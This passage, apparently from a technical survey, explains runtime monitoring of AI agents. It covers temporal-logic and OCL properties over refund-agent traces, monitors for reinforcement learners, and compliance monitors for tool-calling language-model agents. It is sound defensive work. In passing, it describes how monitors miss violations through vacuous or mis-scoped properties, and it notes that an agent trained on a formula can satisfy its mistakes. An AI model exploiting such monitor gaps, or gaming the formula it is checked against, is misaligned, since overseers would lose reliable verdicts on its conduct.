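The first line attaches the condition to every `Trace` object, which the following lines call `self`. `selectByKind(ToolCall)` picks out the tool calls, and `select` keeps those that are refunds. `forAll` and `exists` then require each refund `r` to have an approval `a` with the same order number, an earlier position in the list, and a time at most 600 seconds before the refund. The condition is false for the refund trace. If the shop replaces `forAll` with `reject`, it gets the offending refunds, e6 and e7, instead of a truth value.

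Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, expresses the same property more briefly. Schneider and Traytel (2019), in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, describe it as linear temporal logic extended with real-time constraints and first-order quantification, which means statements about "every" or "some" data value. The property is:

□ ∀o. refund(o) → ⧫[0,600] approve(o)

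- □ means "always": the rest of the formula must hold at every point in the trace.
- ∀o means "for every order number o".
- refund(o) is true at a point where the agent refunds order o.
- → means "implies", so points without a refund satisfy the formula automatically.
- ⧫[0,600] means "once": what follows was true at some point between 0 and 600 seconds ago.
- approve(o) is true where a human approves order o. Because the letter is the same as in refund(o), it must be the same order.

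Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain how to run such a formula. MonPoly looks for violations, so the user enters the negation and leaves out "always" and "for every":

```
refund(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,600] approve(o)
```

A second file declares that `refund` and `approve` each take a whole number. The log lists the events with their timestamps:

```
@9   approve (17)
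@12  refund (17)
@700 refund (17)
@705 refund (18)
```

MonPoly reports which orders `o` satisfy the negated formula and when, in this case 17 at t=700 and 18 at t=705. If a formula is so complicated that this isn't enough, the monitor from Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel's *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* adds a proof tree showing why each reported value satisfies the formula.

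The OCL and MFOTL versions differ slightly when events coincide. In MonPoly, events that share a point in the log have no order. Because the interval [0,600] includes the present, an approval at the same point as a refund counts, even if the human gave it a moment later. The recorder should therefore put the two events at separate points, which may still have the same timestamp. Facts from a single tool call, however, should share a point. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that if they don't, a monitor that advances by one step per event will stretch every time window by the number of facts a call produces.

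MonPoly also restricts the use of "not". If the log records who approved an order as `approve(m,o)`, the formula `refund(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,600] approve(m,o)` has infinitely many solutions for an unapproved refund, because every possible value of `m` satisfies it. MonPoly therefore rejects the formula, and the user has to replace `approve(m,o)` with `EXISTS m. approve(m,o)`, which means that somebody approved the order. In a similar example, Basin and colleagues report that MonPoly's automatic rewriting fails and the user has to make this change by hand.

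Operators that refer to the future need a time limit. MonPoly can check that every request receives a reply within a day, but it delays the verdict until the reply has arrived or the day has passed. At the end of a log, it normally adds an extra time point in the distant future, assuming that nothing else happens. Any request still open at the end of the log therefore counts as unanswered, so the shop should leave this setting on only for runs whose `ended` attribute is true.

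### Checking everything again or updating a table

The OCL condition compares each refund with each approval, so a naive check of 10,000 refunds and 10,000 approvals makes 100 million comparisons. A checker can make fewer comparisons by stopping at the first suitable approval, but `indexOf` may add work by searching the list for each position. This may be acceptable for a nightly check of finished runs. An online monitor that re-evaluated the whole instance after every refund would make about 333 billion comparisons in total if approvals and refunds alternated, because there are k² pairs after the k-th refund.

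An incremental monitor processes each event once and keeps only what it needs for later verdicts. For the strictest reading of the shop's rule, this is a table with the time of the latest approval for each order:

```
on approval of order o at time t:
    latest[o] := t

on refund of order o at time t:
    if latest[o] is missing or t - latest[o] > 600:
        report (t, o)
```

The monitor doesn't need older approvals, because if any approval falls within the last 600 seconds, the latest one does too. On the refund trace, the monitor stores the approval time t=9 for order 17 and accepts the refund at t=12. At t=700 it finds that the approval is 691 seconds old and reports a violation, and at t=705 it finds no entry for order 18 and reports another. For 10,000 refunds and 10,000 approvals, it performs about 20,000 updates and lookups.

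MonPoly builds tables of this kind by evaluating the formula from the innermost part outwards, and updates them as new events arrive. How much it has to store depends on the property. In this example it can delete entries older than 600 seconds, but without a time limit it would have to keep every approved order. According to Basin and colleagues, the memory MonPoly needs can in the worst case grow polynomially with the length of the trace. For very large logs, they split the data and ran several copies of MonPoly in parallel, as in a study with Google that covered more than 26 billion events from two years. For the refund property, the log would be easy to split by order, since a refund of one order never depends on the approval of another.

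The speed of TemPsy-Check shows that slow checking is due more to the evaluation method than to OCL itself. Its precedence function goes through the events only once. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) combines a stored model with incremental queries. On the query that both tools could run, its implementation was slower than MonPoly when it kept old elements but faster when it deleted them. MonPoly could not run the other query because it restricts negation.

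The shop could sensibly use both an incremental monitor during the run and a stored trace instance afterwards. The monitor can stop a refund in time, and the shop can use the stored instance to check properties for which the monitor kept no table.

### Counting, and reaching something in many steps

The languages differ in what they can express at all:

| | TemPsy | OCL on a trace instance | MFOTL in MonPoly |
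|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits | yes | yes, by subtracting times | yes, as intervals |
| The same order in two events | only if the event names contain it | yes | yes, with limits on "not" |
| Counting | occurrences of one event name | yes | yes, including sums and averages |
| Reachability in any number of steps | no | yes | no |

Counting is what the shop needs to catch the second refund of order 17 whatever its timing. In MonPoly it can search for refunds of an order that the agent has already refunded:

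```
refund(o) AND (c <- CNT i;o ONCE (refund(o) AND tp(i))) AND NOT c <= 1
```

`CNT` counts the refunds so far for each order `o` and stores the result in `c`. The event's position in the log, `tp(i)`, is needed because MonPoly stores results as sets, which merge identical entries. Without it, the two refunds of order 17 would count as one. Basin and colleagues give a banking example with a limit of $10,000 in 30 days, in which Alice withdraws $6,000 twice. Without the positions, the total would be $6,000 and MonPoly would miss the violation.

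TemPsy can limit how many times an event name occurs, but not how many times it occurs for each order. In *A Model-driven Approach to Trace Checking of Temporal Properties with Aggregations*, Boufaied, Bianculli and Briand extend it with average response times and average and maximum numbers of events. They chose these because such patterns covered more than 80% of the industrial requirements in an earlier field study of service-based applications. Their tool checks a trace of one million events in about 6 to 15 seconds, whereas the existing tool they compared it with could handle only about 1,500 events.

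The extension calculates its time window backwards from the last event of the selected sub-trace. With the scope `globally`, a rule such as "at most four refunds in any ten minutes of the last hour" covers only the final hour of the run and would miss a burst of refunds earlier. The extension also divides the hour into fixed blocks of ten minutes. Four refunds at the end of one block and four at the start of the next would pass, even if all eight took place within a minute. MonPoly avoids both problems because it checks a window ending at each event.

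Reachability is harder because a chain of actions can break a rule that no single action breaks. Suppose the refund agent can also share folders, and no customer's file may end up where an outside company could obtain it. One action shares folder A, which holds a customer's file, with folder B, and another shares B with folder C, which belongs to the outside company. Together, these actions put the file within the company's reach. Kekatos and colleagues call the requirement that rules this out containment. They study the military equivalent, in which an agent that organises medical evacuations opens a data channel that puts a casualty's record within reach of a partner who must not have it.

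They argue that no single MFOTL formula can express containment for networks of every size. A formula can state that folder B is reachable from folder A in one, two or three steps, but every formula has a fixed length, so a long enough chain will exceed what it covers. "Reachable in any number of steps" is the transitive closure of "reachable in one step", which first-order logic can't define for finite networks of unlimited size. The temporal operators don't help because they range over moments in time, not connections between folders.

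Kekatos and colleagues concede that this result alone matters little in practice, because if the network is known and small, one long formula can list all possible paths. Their main argument is that the agent changes the network during the run, so a list of paths made at the start becomes wrong as soon as the agent opens a new channel. They also acknowledge that a formula can use the current connections at each moment and cover all chains up to a fixed number of folders. Such a formula remains correct when connections change, as long as the network never grows beyond that number. For a shop with twenty folders, MFOTL is therefore inconvenient but possible. The argument also doesn't cover logics with recursion, which can express transitive closure.

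OCL has an operation for this purpose. As the standard's definition, which the blog Modeling Languages quotes, explains, `closure` starts with a collection, applies an expression to each element, adds the results, and repeats this until nothing new appears. OMG's record of an issue with OCL 2.3 also notes that first-order logic cannot express the concept, and suggests defining it through such a procedure. If the trace contains snapshots of the folders, the shop can write:

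```
context Snapshot inv containment:
  self.files->forAll(f |
    f.folder->closure(d | d.sharedWith)->forAll(d | d.internal))
```

For each file, `closure` collects its folder and every folder reachable from that folder through sharing, and all of these must be internal. The checker reads the connections in each snapshot, so the condition doesn't change when the agent shares another folder. However, the metamodel now needs states as well as events.

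The recorder can also calculate reachability itself and log the result as an event, which MonPoly can use like any other. Kekatos and colleagues do this for one of their temporal rules, which requires an authorisation before any action that brings a record closer to a partner. This can keep the monitor simple, but its verdict then depends on a calculation outside the formula, and that calculation needs its own tests.

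### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

A property can be vacuously true, meaning that it holds because the trace contains nothing it applies to. If the log contains `refund` but somebody writes `globally approve preceding Refund` with a capital letter, the property holds on every trace, because no event has that name. Scopes can have the same effect. Under the formal definition above, a TemPsy property must hold on every sub-trace that the scope selects, so the property is true if the scope selects none.

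One of the example requirements in Dou and colleagues' technical report shows how easily this happens. In English, it requires that the office notify an applicant within three days of approving a card, and before production of the card starts. The TemPsy version is:

```
before ICM.issueCard
  ICM.notifyApproval responding at most 3*24*3600 tu ICM.approveRequest
```

The scope ends when the office issues the card, but production starts earlier. An office that approves a request, produces the card, notifies the applicant and then issues the card, all within three days, breaks the English rule but satisfies the formula. If the office approves the request but never notifies the applicant or issues a card, the scope selects nothing, so the property is true. Another requirement for the same procedure uses the wrong pattern. In English, collecting the applicant's physical details in time must lead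 to a card, but the formula uses precedence, which only forbids producing and issuing a card without collecting the details first. An office that collects them and then does nothing therefore satisfies the formula.

A scope can also exclude events that the property depends on. On the refund trace, `before policyUpdate approve preceding refund` holds because both doubtful refunds come after the update at t=650. With `after policyUpdate`, the property fails, but it would also fail for a refund issued after the update but approved just before it. This second failure is correct if the shop wants a new approval under each policy, and a false alarm otherwise.

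Omitting the link between data values is probably the most dangerous error for agents, because a property without it looks right and still catches some violations. Kekatos and colleagues test the same error as an attack in which the agent holds an authorisation for one casualty and uses it for another.

The remedy is to test each property on small traces whose correct verdicts are known beforehand. Some of them must violate the property, because a misspelt or vacuous property passes every harmless trace. The most useful traces differ from an acceptable run in only one respect:

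| Test trace | Some approval earlier | Same order | Same order, at most 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve 17 at t=0, refund 17 at t=600 | holds | holds | holds |
| approve 17 at t=0, refund 17 at t=601 | holds | holds | violated |
| approve 17 at t=0, refund 18 at t=10 | holds | violated | violated |
| refund 17 at t=10, approve 17 at t=20 | violated | violated | violated |
| approve 17 at t=0, no refund | holds, untested | holds, untested | holds, untested |

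The trace with order 18 reveals a missing comparison of order numbers, and the traces at 600 and 601 seconds reveal an error at the edge of the time window. For runs like the last one, the monitor should report how many refunds it checked, so that readers can tell "no violations in 5,000 refunds" from "no violations in 0 refunds".

Properties also need to be checked on harmless traces. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor looked up the same authorisation in two ways, by the recipient's name for direct transfers and by the recipient's security domain for new channels. Their handwritten attack contained no authorisation, so both lookups correctly failed and nobody noticed the inconsistency. When the researchers generated random variations, the monitor refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent had obtained an authorisation before opening a legitimate channel.

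A monitor with a bug can give a wrong verdict even when the property is correct. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, proved a monitor correct with a proof assistant, compared its output with that of two unverified monitors, and found discrepancies in both. A team can make a similar comparison with less effort by running the OCL condition and the MonPoly formula on the same traces and investigating every disagreement.

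A check can also fail because of a fault in the recorder. In *Model-Based Trace-Checking*, Howard, Gruner and colleagues (2011) recorded runs of an online travel agency and replayed them against formal models of how it should behave. The first apparent error they found arose because they had placed the recording code at the wrong point in the program.

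## Monitoring a reinforcement learner during and after training

The refund agent's trace records what the agent did and when. A reinforcement learner's trace should also record what the agent expected from each action, because many of these algorithms learn by adjusting such expectations, which they store as Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state estimates the total reward that will follow the action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value unless it is exploring, which means trying an action to see what happens.

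Training usually consists of episodes, each a separate attempt at the task, and an episode consists of steps. A suitable metamodel could have a class `Step` with these attributes:

| Attribute | What a monitor needs it for |
|---|---|
| `episode`, `step` | the order of steps, and telling early training from late |
| `observation` | properties about states, as far as the agent can see them |
| `action` | properties about what the agent may do |
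| `reward` | whether performance improves |
| `values`: the Q-value of each available action | whether the agent took the action it rated highest |
| `exploratory`: true or false | telling an experiment from the agent's best guess |
| `policyVersion` | which policy a violation belongs to |

The learner updates its Q-values as soon as a reward arrives, so the recorder has to copy them first. Otherwise the trace may show a different highest-valued action from the one the agent acted on.

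### Storing the history of training

In *Event-driven temporal models for explanations*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2021) apply a trace metamodel to reinforcement learners. They built ETeMoX to explain an agent's decisions to developers, not to check properties. The metamodel comes from their earlier work on software that adapts to its surroundings. A `Log` contains `Decision` and `Observation` objects. Each decision refers to the observation it was based on, the action taken, and an `ActionBelief` for every available action. For a reinforcement learner, the `ActionBelief` holds the Q-value.

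A record passes through four components:

1. The translator receives a message from the learner at every step and parses it. Developers have to write a new translator for each case study.
2. The filter searches the stream of messages for patterns that the user has defined, and passes on only the steps that match.
3. The temporal model component turns each remaining message into an instance of the metamodel and stores it in a temporal graph database. Such a database keeps objects as nodes, references as edges, and earlier versions of both. It saves only what has changed since the previous version.
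4. The explainer runs queries over this history. In its query language, `decision.versions` returns every stored version of a decision.

The case study simulates two drones that carry mobile base stations and serve 1,050 users, as they might after a transmission tower fails. At each step a drone moves in one of four directions or stays where it is, and its reward depends on how many users it connects. Training lasted ten episodes of 2,000 steps, which makes 40,000 versions for the two drones. The researchers trained the drones with three algorithms. Q-learning updates a table of Q-values by the rule

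Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here, s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of future rewards. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. SARSA replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent takes next. DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network. All three methods produce Q-values, so the study does not test how well the metamodel suits learners that don't use Q-values.

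To save space, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues tried keeping only some of the steps. They then queried each database for the average number of connected users per episode. The ranges cover the three algorithms:

| Steps kept | Versions | Storage (MB) | Query time (s) | p-value against full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 40,000 | 126–162 | 42–43 | |
| every 10th | 4,000 | 15–24 | 4.6–4.8 | 0.88–0.95 |
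| every 100th | 400 | 1.7–1.9 | 0.34–0.38 | 0.37–0.62 |
| every 500th | 80 | 0.46–0.95 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.0001–0.005 |

Only the sparsest sample differed significantly from the full history (p < 0.05). With only every tenth step sampled, the query also returned the same best episode for each algorithm as it did on the full history. However, the statistical test used only ten episode averages per database, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

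Sampled steps can still give useful averages, but they are not enough to check most safety properties. If a drone enters a forbidden area for a single step, a recorder that keeps every tenth step has a one-in-ten chance of storing the violation. Filtering for the relevant event is safer. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues kept only the steps where the chosen action did not have the highest Q-value, which they took as a sign of exploration. Their filter kept 562 steps for Q-learning, 3,195 for SARSA and 3,126 for DQN, in 9 to 21 MB, and a query over the full history found the same steps. But the reward averages calculated from these steps were less reliable, especially for DQN, because exploratory steps are not typical of the rest.

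The filter also undercounts exploration. When an agent picks one of five actions at random, it picks the highest-valued action a fifth of the time, and that step looks like an ordinary decision. An agent that explored on 10% of its steps would appear to explore on 8%. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues acknowledge that their metamodel has no attribute for exploration and that the query can misclassify decisions when several actions share the highest value. Recording `exploratory` when the agent chooses an action avoids having to infer it later.

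### Explanatory queries as property checks

The exploration query comes close to a property check, because it tests a condition on each recorded decision. With the class `Step`, and with each element of `values` holding an action and its estimate, a developer could write in OCL:

```
context Step inv greedyChoice:
  not self.exploratory implies
    self.values->forAll(v | self.values->exists(c |
      c.action = self.action and c.estimate >= v.estimate))
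```

One property requires every step that is not exploratory to use an action with the highest Q-value. A violation would point to a fault in the software that selects actions, or in the recorder. After training, once the developers have switched off exploration, a simpler property can require `exploratory` to be false at every step.

Another ETeMoX query detects handovers, in which a user's connection passes from one drone to the other. The developers expected few handovers if the drones cooperated well. The query reports a handover from drone 1 to drone 2 if the user's signal from drone 1 is above a threshold at step t, and three steps later the signal from drone 2 is above the threshold and stronger than that from drone 1. This is a temporal property with a time distance. The query returns each violation with the user, episode and steps involved.

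The searches found 1,784 handovers for Q-learning, 590 for SARSA and 82,176 for DQN. These are about 0.004%, 0.001% and 0.2% of the 42 million combinations of step, drone and user that each search examined. The searches took 15 minutes, 19 minutes and over two hours respectively, so they are only practical after the run. An incremental monitor would be much faster, because it would only have to store the last three steps.

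The condition also fails to require that drone 1 have the stronger signal at the start, so a user within good range of both drones can count as handed over even though nothing has changed. In their discussion, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues partly attribute Q-learning's better performance to its having fewer handovers than the other two algorithms, but by their own count SARSA had only a third as many as Q-learning.

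None of the queries returns a verdict, because nobody had set a limit. If the developers had allowed 1,000 handovers per training run, SARSA would have passed and the other two would have failed. The average number of connected users would also need a minimum before a monitor could return a verdict on it.

No published study appears to have run OCL or similar constraints on trace instances from a reinforcement learner and reported how many known violations they caught. *A Framework for History-Aware Hyperparameter Optimisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the ETeMoX researchers, instead uses stored histories to tune the learning algorithm's settings. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* evaluates temporal-logic queries on stored models, but for software that adapts by rules. For now, a team that wants to check a learner this way can rely on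 the speed measurements for conventional software, but has to measure the accuracy of the checks itself.

### Forbidden actions and poor learning

Forbidden behaviour and failure to learn need different monitors, because a drone may enter a forbidden area while learning well, or obey every rule and never improve. Most work that combines reinforcement learning with temporal logic deals with forbidden behaviour, and often uses the monitor to change training as well as observe it.

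*A runtime monitoring framework to enforce invariants on reinforcement learning agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano et al., 2019) blocks forbidden actions while the agent learns. Each monitor enforces a property in a given context, and a supervising program switches the monitors on and off as the context changes. The monitors blocked dangerous actions in all the randomly generated test environments, and feedback through the reward helped the agent reach its goal sooner. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) also enforces its formulas throughout training, because a violation by a physical robot can interrupt learning and require a human to step in. As with blocked tool calls, the trace should record both the action the agent proposed and the one it carried out.

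A monitor can also supply the reward. In Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues' *RMLGym* (2023), the training environment turns selected data from each step, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole it balances, into an event and sends it to a formal monitor. The monitor returns one of four verdicts. "True" and "false" are final, while "currently true" and "currently false" mean that the property is undecided but would be true or false if the run ended now. In the sample configuration, "true" earns a reward of 1, "false" earns −1, and the other two earn 0.

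*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) specifies that such a monitor must read the state that an action leads to, not the state the agent is leaving. A monitor that is one step behind would reward or punish the wrong action. When developers use the same property for training and checking, the agent learns to satisfy the formula as written, including its mistakes, so a clean record on that formula is weak evidence that the agent does what they meant. It seems wise to keep some properties out of the reward and use them only for checking.

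Monitors for poor learning look at the training process instead. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, present a tool for learners that use neural networks. It checks the training trace for signs of trouble, some of them early in training, some late and some throughout:

| When | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|
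| first 20% of episodes | the spread of rewards hardly changes |
| last 20% of episodes | the agent is stuck at a low reward |
| throughout | the agent repeats the same action more than ten times |
| throughout | the network's outputs for a fixed set of states shift sharply between two updates |

The researchers collected eleven faulty programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with twelve known faults. RLExplorer diagnosed ten of the faults and made the programs run 16% longer on average. One of the two it missed was a wrong calculation of discounted rewards, although the tool warned that the reward remained far below its maximum. In a separate study, 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults with the tool as by manual debugging.

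These results provide little information about false alarms. RLExplorer reported additional problems in some of the programs, and the researchers judged by hand that these were related to the main fault. But all the forum programs were faulty, so the test could not measure the benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs on which a monitor reports a violation. Some of the default limits would probably raise this rate. For example, a car that rightly stays in its lane for eleven steps repeats the same action more than ten times. Users can change the limits, which the researchers chose through trial and error and expert advice.

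### Has the agent learned enough, and how long will it take?

The warning signs in RLExplorer are rules of thumb. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho instead derive three properties of learning from the mathematics of Markov decision processes, which are models with states, a choice of actions in each state, and probabilities for each action's outcomes. They illustrate the properties with their police patrol scheduler. All three depend on the value of a state, V(s), which is the total discounted reward expected when the agent starts in s and follows its policy.

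Their property for the quality of learning is:

max bias(s)/V(s) < 0.05  and  max σ(s)/V(s) < 0.02

The maximum is over all states. The bias is the estimated systematic error in V(s), and σ is its standard deviation. Both shrink as the trace grows. The limits of 5% and 2% are only illustrations. The monitor works as follows:

1. It queries the policy to find out what the agent does in each state.
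2. It reads every recorded step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state.
3. From these, it estimates the probability of each next state and the expected reward.
4. It calculates the value of each state from the estimates, and then the bias and standard deviation.
5. It divides both by the value and compares the results with the limits.

The calculation requires every action to have occurred at least once in every state. The patrol scheduler has eighteen states and three actions, so the trace must contain 54 combinations. Until it does, the monitor reports "unverified". It then reports "violated" until the estimates are accurate enough, and "satisfied" afterwards. "Not yet" would be a clearer label than "violated", because more data can reverse this verdict, whereas "violated" is final in Leucker and Schallhart's scheme.

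In the simulation, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho could compare the estimates with the true values. When the monitor first reported "satisfied", the actual error was smaller than the estimated bias. Satisfying the property shows that the trace contains enough data to learn from, but not that the agent has used the data well. The monitor calculates its own estimates, so it could still report "satisfied" if a faulty learner had ignored half the rewards. It also has to store the whole trace and repeat the calculation each time, and if it has no access to the policy, it must estimate that too.

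An agent may have plenty of data and still follow a mediocre policy. For this case, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho compare the value of the current policy with the value of the best one. Neither is known exactly, so the monitor calculates a plausible range for each, V − bias ± 2σ, with negative results set to zero. This assumes that rewards are never negative and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The ratio of the two values then lies between these bounds:

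lower bound = lowest value of the current policy / highest value of the best policy

upper bound = highest value of the current policy / lowest value of the best policy, but at most 1

The example property requires a lower bound of at least 50% and an upper bound of at least 70% in every state. Suppose the current policy has a value between 4 and 5 in one state, and the best policy has a value between 5 and 8. The bounds are 4/8 = 50% and 5/5 = 100%, so the state passes. If the ranges are instead 3 to 3.3 and 5 to 6, the bounds are 3/6 = 50% and 3.3/5 = 66%, and the state fails because the upper bound is below 70%.

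The monitor finds the best policy from one part of the trace, 5% in the example, and estimates that policy's value from the rest. If it used the same data for both, it would favour actions that had done well by chance and overestimate their value. The estimates must also meet the accuracy limits above, and in the sample run the property held only after they did. However, the "best" policy is only the best that the monitor could find in its small part of the trace, so if a much better one exists, the current policy looks closer to the optimum than it is.

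The property for time to learn sets a limit on how many steps the agent needs to evaluate a new policy. Each full update of the Q-values reduces the remaining change by at least the factor g = 1 − α(1 − γ). If D is the largest possible initial change and ε the change that counts as negligible, the number of updates is

M = log(D/ε) / log(1/g)

A real agent visits one state at a time, so the monitor multiplies M by the number of steps between visits to the rarest relevant state-action pair. In the patrol example, α is 0.75 and γ is 0.5, so g = 0.625. Rewards range from 0 to 3, so D = 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, and with ε = 0.05, M = 10.2. If the schedule is fixed and each state recurs every six shifts, multiplying by six gives 61.1 steps, which rounds up to the 62 that Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho report. (Their formula rounds M up first, which would give 66.) In the simulation, the agent needed only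 about 30 steps, or five nights instead of ten.

The estimate was conservative here, but it is not a guarantee, because it treats a certain number of visits to every state as equivalent to the same number of full updates. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho call this a rough assumption. None of the three monitors can yet handle continuous states and actions, which rules out many learners that use neural networks.

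### Predicting violations from Q-values

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes retrospective monitors, which assess what has already happened, from predictive ones, which also forecast the system's behaviour. Forecasting matters because a monitor that detects a crash only after it happens cannot help prevent it. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a predictive monitor for trained agents that use Q-learning with neural networks.

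SMARLA first runs the agent many times and labels each episode as safe or unsafe. Most states occur too rarely to learn anything from, so it groups states with similar Q-values. It divides each Q-value by a number d, rounds up, and groups states that have the same results for every action. With d = 0.2, a state with Q-values of 1.31 and 0.85 becomes (7, 5), and so does one with 1.38 and 0.97. SMARLA then represents each episode as a list of ones and zeros that shows which groups have occurred in it so far. It uses these lists to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each make their own prediction, to tell safe episodes from unsafe ones.

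While the agent runs, the forest estimates the probability of a violation after every step. SMARLA also calculates a confidence interval from the disagreement between the trees, and raises the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. The researchers tested it on 1,000 new episodes in each of three standard environments:

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
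| What counts as a violation | cart strays too far from the centre | car crosses the left border | collision |
| Training episodes (unsafe ones) | 2,200 (215) | 2,200 (279) | 4,000 (222) |
| States before grouping | 424,962 | 247,035 | 115,730 |
| Groups | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
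| Average steps left before the violation | 104 | 74 | 3 |

The results for the first two environments are excellent. In Highway Driving, the warning came with 45% of the episode left, which was three steps on average and sometimes only one. SMARLA also raised false alarms in about 5% of safe episodes. Since only 59 episodes were unsafe, at least 44% of the alarms would have been false even if SMARLA had caught every collision. On a real road, where collisions are far rarer than one in 17 episodes, nearly all alarms would be false at this rate.

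Requiring more certainty before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays detection. In Cart-Pole, basing the alarm on the lower end of the confidence interval produced no false alarms, but the average alarm came at step 57 instead of 41. In Highway Driving, counting how often each group occurs, instead of only recording whether it occurs, improved the later predictions but increased false alarms from 46 to 67.

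SMARLA only estimates which continuation is likely, so even a prediction of 90% is not a verdict of "violated", and the agent may still recover. A narrow confidence interval does not change this. The interval measures how much the trees disagree and becomes narrower as the forest grows, even if all the trees have learned from the same unrepresentative episodes. Acting on a prediction also makes it hard to check. If the monitor stops the car, nobody finds out whether a collision would have followed. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by letting every episode run to its end. In operation, a trace should store predictions separately from verdicts, as events that include the probability and any intervention. An episode that the monitor interrupted should not count as a correct prediction.

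### After the policy changes

If a drone entered a forbidden area at step 312, the verdict "violated" stands even after the policy is updated. A verdict of "satisfied" on a finished run also stands, but it is evidence only about the policy that produced the run. If version 3 completed 1,000 episodes without a violation and version 4 has not completed any, the violation rate of version 4 is unknown. Once version 4 has completed 100 episodes without a violation, the developers can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 3%, assuming the episodes are independent.

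When a policy update occurs during a run, the monitor should keep its memory, because the property covers the whole run. For instance, the refund monitor keeps its table of approval times unless the shop wants approvals to expire when the policy is updated.

Statistics need more care. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho distinguish changes of the policy, of the reward and of the environment, and consider how each affects the estimated learning time. Their distinction also helps to decide what else a monitor can keep:

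| | New policy | New reward | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on finished runs | keep | keep | keep |
| Probabilities of next states, for each action | keep | keep | restart |
| Expected rewards | keep | restart | restart, unless known to be unaffected |
| Values of states | recalculate | recalculate with new rewards | recalculate with new probabilities |
| Violation rate and benign firing rate | restart | keep until the policy changes | restart |
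| Predictor trained on Q-values | retrain | retrain once the Q-values change | test again, and retrain if necessary |

The probabilities of next states stay the same under a new policy because they describe what each action leads to, however often the agent chooses it. The monitor can therefore calculate the new policy's value from old data if the old policy tried the relevant actions. If the environment changes, the monitor has to collect new data before it can estimate the learning time as above. Until then, it can use a worst-case figure from Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, which ignores any combination of state and action that makes up less than a chosen share of the steps. With a share of 1%, the worst-case figure for the patrol example is about 1,020 steps, instead of 62.

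SMARLA is more fragile, because its groups depend on the size of the Q-values. If the developers double all rewards and retrain the agent, it may learn the same behaviour with Q-values twice as large. The states then fall into different groups, and the forest's training no longer supports its predictions. SMARLA ignores groups that were absent from its training data, which worked in the tests because there were few of them. After an update there could be many, so a sudden rise in their number would be a useful warning. Zolfagharian and colleagues leave the effect of retraining the predictor to future work.

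An agent that learns during operation raises a further difficulty, because it may change its policy at every step. Restarting the statistics each time would leave only one step of data per version. A practical alternative is to start a new version only when behaviour has changed noticeably, which can be measured with Bouchoucha and colleagues' check for sharp shifts. The check compares the network's outputs on a fixed set of states before and after an update, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and warns if the result exceeds 0.1. To decide when a new version begins, the monitor should compare the updated policy with the policy at the start of the current version rather than the one just before the update, since many small changes can add up to a different policy without any one of them exceeding the limit.

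## Monitoring language-model agents that call tools

A reinforcement learner's trace is mostly numbers, whereas much of a language-model agent's trace is text. A tool call such as `refund(17)` is nearly an event already because it has a name and an argument. But if a customer writes "please delete everything you have on me", software has to identify this as an erasure request and determine whose data it concerns before a monitor can check anything. A mistake in converting text to events can make the verdict wrong even if the property and the monitor are correct.

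Monitoring tools handle natural-language text in different ways. AgentLTL, the tool by Elkoussy and Perez, mostly avoids it by checking the names, arguments and results of tool calls directly. *MENTOR* (2026) checks the order and arguments of calls with formal rules, but uses a second language model to label the task description and any tool results written in natural language. C-Trace labels every message and call by searching for patterns.

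### From messages and calls to typed events

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, present C-Trace as a monitor for four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. It intercepts the agent's messages and tool calls and turns each step into one of six types of event:

| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| `UserMsg` | a message from the user |
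| `AsstMsg` | a reply from the agent |
| `ToolCall` | a tool call with its arguments |
| `ToolRet` | the result of a tool call |
| `Consent` | consent to a purpose, such as marketing |
| `Erasure` | a clear request to delete a person's data |

C-Trace then annotates each event with the categories of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. In the researchers' main example, an online shop declares support, sales and marketing as its agent's purposes. A table assigns each tool one of these purposes, and C-Trace adds any other purpose the user names in the request. It finds the data categories by searching messages and arguments for patterns. A call to `lookup_customer` becomes a `ToolCall` with the categories "email" and "order number" and the purpose "support".

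The four predicates use these annotations:

| Principle | Condition on every event |
|---|---|
| Consent | If the event processes personal data for some purpose, an earlier event records consent to that purpose. Purposes that the shop has marked as a "legitimate interest" are exempt. |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose of the event is on the declared list. |
| Data minimisation | If the event is a tool call, each of its data categories is necessary for at least one of its purposes. |
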